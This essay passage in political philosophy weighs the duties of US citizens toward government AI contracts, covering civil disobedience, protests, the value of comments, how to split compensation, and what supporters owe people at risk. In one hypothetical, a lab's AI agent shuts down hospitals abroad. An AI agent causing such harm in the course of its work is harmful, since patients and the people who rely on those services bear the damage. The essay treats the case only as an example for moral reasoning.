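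Disobedience seems to be a duty only when the wrong is grave and fairly clear, lawful means have failed, and breaking the law is likely to help. The Freedom Riders met these conditions. Southern states were ignoring Supreme Court rulings against segregated travel, and many Black Southerners could not vote. Informed people still disagree about how dangerous the AI race is, and a new Congress is about to take office, so an ordinary opponent of the contracts has no duty to break the law now. That could change if, for instance, the government hid evidence of a serious danger and punished people for asking about it.

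### Seven things a citizen can do

Ability to help is one basis for deciding who should do most, but *The Capacity to Aid* (Ballivian, 2019) quotes Miller's warning that ability mixes two things, how effective a person's help would be and how much they would have to sacrifice to give it. The table separates the two and ranks the actions for someone with an ordinary job and no special influence, starting with the one they have the least excuse for neglecting.

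| Action | Cost | Likely effect of one more person |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what the government buys | An hour a year | None by itself, but the other actions depend on it |
| Voting with AI in mind | Little, if she votes anyway | Tiny, and mixed up with every other issue |
| Commenting on a purchasing rule | An evening | Small, but greater if she makes a new point |
| Supporting a disclosure suit | A donation | A small share in a lasting result |
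| Organising | An evening a week | Uncertain, but possibly the largest |
| Protesting | Half a day | Small, unless many people come |
| Civil disobedience | Arrest, perhaps a job | Unpredictable, and it may backfire |

OpenAI's deal for classified networks shows why citizens who oppose the spending first need to learn about it. The company announced the deal on the evening of Friday 27 February 2026, and by Tuesday critics had pushed Sam Altman into promising changes. The terms of the 2025 agreements were secret and drew no such reaction when the labs signed them.

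Voters elected a new Congress in November, but there is little sign that government AI contracts influenced the result. Comments have had a clearer effect. GSA narrowed its any-lawful-use licence after objections, mostly from industry. It still has to hold a formal rulemaking on the clause, so citizens will have another chance to comment.

The Intercept's lawsuit revealed the text of the Pentagon contracts and made OpenAI and the Pentagon answer publicly for the "minimal refusal rates" clause. A reader who gives $20 to a news organization that brings such suits can take a little of the credit.

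The best-known protest was on Tuesday 3 March outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. KALW's *Pentagon deal sparks protest outside of OpenAI HQ in San Francisco* (2026) links it to QuitGPT, an activist group. The protest came only four days after the deal, which shows how quickly organising can bring people together. Hunter (2026) put the crowd at about a hundred in *SF OpenAI Pentagon Protest 01*, a photographer's record of the day.

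The protest probably did not cause OpenAI's first concession, which Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* shortly after six that morning, San Francisco time. Altman called the original deal "opportunistic and sloppy", and according to AFP's *OpenAI robotics manager resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026), he promised that the company's models would not be used for domestic surveillance of Americans. Later that week, Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* described OpenAI as seeking further safeguards because its first changes had failed to reassure the public. The protesters may have contributed to this second effort.

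All these changes concerned how the Pentagon may use the models. None slowed the AI race, and few of the protesters seem to have asked for that. Open Magazine's *‘QuitGPT’* (2026) reports that some were there to protest AI's environmental footprint or its use of artists' work. In August, students protested outside OpenAI's new lobbying office in Washington. Common Dreams (2026) quotes a complaint about jobs and drinking water. There is no sign that the protest affected any contract.

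The clearest case of civil disobedience concerns another government's contract. In August 2025 seven people, including two Microsoft employees, occupied the office of the company's president, Brad Smith, to protest the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud services. Police arrested them, and Microsoft fired the two employees. A month later the company cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit. But it did so after investigating a report in *The Guardian* that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, so the reporting probably achieved more than the sit-in.

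### Whether this asks too much

Young's critics worry that her theory makes everyone responsible for everything. Barry and Macdonald draw a useful distinction between how stringent a duty is, meaning how hard it is to excuse yourself from it, and how much it demands. A duty can be stringent and still demand very little. An opponent of the AI contracts has no good excuse for never finding out what the government buys, but a fairly modest excuse, such as having a new baby, is enough for her to skip an evening session on purchasing rules.

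It would be unfair if a citizen who opposes the spending had to do more whenever other citizens did less than their share. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, raises a similar issue by asking whether countries that keep a climate agreement must also make up for those that break it. The citizen might still have reason to do more if the danger were great and the extra effort small, but then the others would owe her something for it.

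A citizen's vote changes almost nothing, but a tiny chance of reducing a huge risk can still be worth an evening of her time. Suppose again that federal purchases add eight expected deaths. If the comment she spends an evening writing had a one-in-100,000 chance of leading to an audit rule that halved the added risk, it would prevent 0.00004 expected deaths. American officials value preventing one death at $13 million, so her comment would be worth about $500. If the chance were one in ten million, it would be worth about $5, and she might do better to spend the evening on something else. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, which is a good reason to start with the actions that take the least effort.

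The strongest objection is that other causes are more urgent. Miller mentions people who say we should tackle global poverty before climate change, and he thinks they deserve a serious answer. Someone who spends her free evenings raising money for malaria nets may well save more lives than she would by campaigning about AI contracts. If her duty rests only on her ability to help, she can reasonably use that ability elsewhere. A duty based on her own contribution is harder to transfer, because you can't repay a debt to one person by giving money to another. But her contribution to the race is so small that an hour's reading and a thoughtful vote would probably fulfill that duty.

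### A dissenter asks not to pay

Suppose the government recklessly supports an AI lab, and one of the lab's agents shuts down hospitals abroad. The United States accepts that it owes $16 billion in compensation, an average of $100 for each of 160 million tax returns. A nurse who spent two years campaigning against the contracts asks to be exempt.

Two of her neighbours supported the contracts. One is a baker who earns $50,000, as she does, and the other is a surgeon who earns $200,000. Together, the three must pay $300.

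| Rule | Nurse | Baker | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| By ability to pay | $50 | $50 | $200 |
| By past support | $0 | $150 | $150 |
| Half by support, half by ability | $25 | $100 | $175 |

The last row applies Collins's proposal that each member's share should depend on why the group has to pay. She imagines five teenagers moving furniture together. Tim is chatting instead of watching his feet and drops his end of a bookcase on a child, while Dawn has taken great care. If the group owes money only because of carelessness, Collins thinks Tim should pay and Dawn should not. If the group has to pay partly because it is able to help, she thinks everyone should contribute to that part according to their means. The table is based on the assumptions that the two reasons count equally and that past support is a form of carelessness.

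This seems right for five teenagers, but a country could not do the same. Ballots are secret, so the baker could say he had opposed the contracts too. If the government charged people for opinions they had expressed, they would stop expressing them. It is also nearly impossible to measure what each person contributed. *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent* (Iwaki, 2024) calls this the "disentanglement problem". Measuring ability is much easier, and tax authorities already do it.

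The government should therefore recover what it can from the lab and raise the rest through ordinary taxes, which depend roughly on ability to pay. The nurse would owe about $50. She can fairly complain that she did more than most people to prevent the harm. But the patients still need the money, and if she doesn't pay, part of her share will fall on equally blameless people, including children who will pay it later through the national debt. She is entitled to an official admission that people like her were right, and to a serious effort to make the lab pay first.

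### What a supporter owes the people at risk

The baker supports the contracts in good faith. He has read METR's best guess that the risk from current models is low, he fears a world led by the Chinese government more than an accident, and he thinks soldiers should have good tools. He may be right. If he is wrong, his mistake is reasonable and he deserves little blame.

A supporter of the spending still owes the people at risk a reason they could take seriously. He might tell a farmer in Peru that it will make a war less likely, and that the farmer would suffer in that war too, if he has grounds for believing this. Keeping America ahead is not a reason the farmer could be expected to accept. The supporter should also be able to say what would change his mind, such as a lab losing control of a model or China agreeing to inspections. If he can't think of anything, he is not really weighing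 the farmer's safety.

His own view gives him reason to support precautions. Someone who wants American labs to lead because they are more careful than their rivals should want proof that they are careful, and an outside audit could provide some at low cost. He may also have more influence than the nurse, since politicians tend to listen to voters they could lose. By Young's criterion of power, he may owe more effort on safety than she does, although he is less worried.

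If a harm follows, a supporter of the contracts should pay his share without complaint, even if the contracts were justified. He is like Miller's driver, who was right to hurry to the hospital but still owed something for the damaged car. Someone who expects other people to accept a risk for a greater good should expect to help compensate them if they are harmed.

Good faith is also harder to maintain as more evidence becomes public. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that Young's theory plays down the culpability of Americans who re-elected George W. Bush and so voted to continue the Iraq war. Similarly, someone who votes in 2028 for a government that pays labs without asking for audits will know far more about the labs' failures than a voter could have in 2024. They need not change their vote, but they will have less excuse for ignoring the danger.

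The nurse has similar duties to the people her own policy might endanger. If the United States stopped buying from its labs and this let a hostile government take the lead, people in Taiwan could suffer, and they never agreed to that risk either. She should be able to explain to them why restraint is worth it. She and the baker will probably keep disagreeing about the contracts, but when GSA opens its rulemaking, they could both ask it to require an outside audit of every lab that sells to the government.
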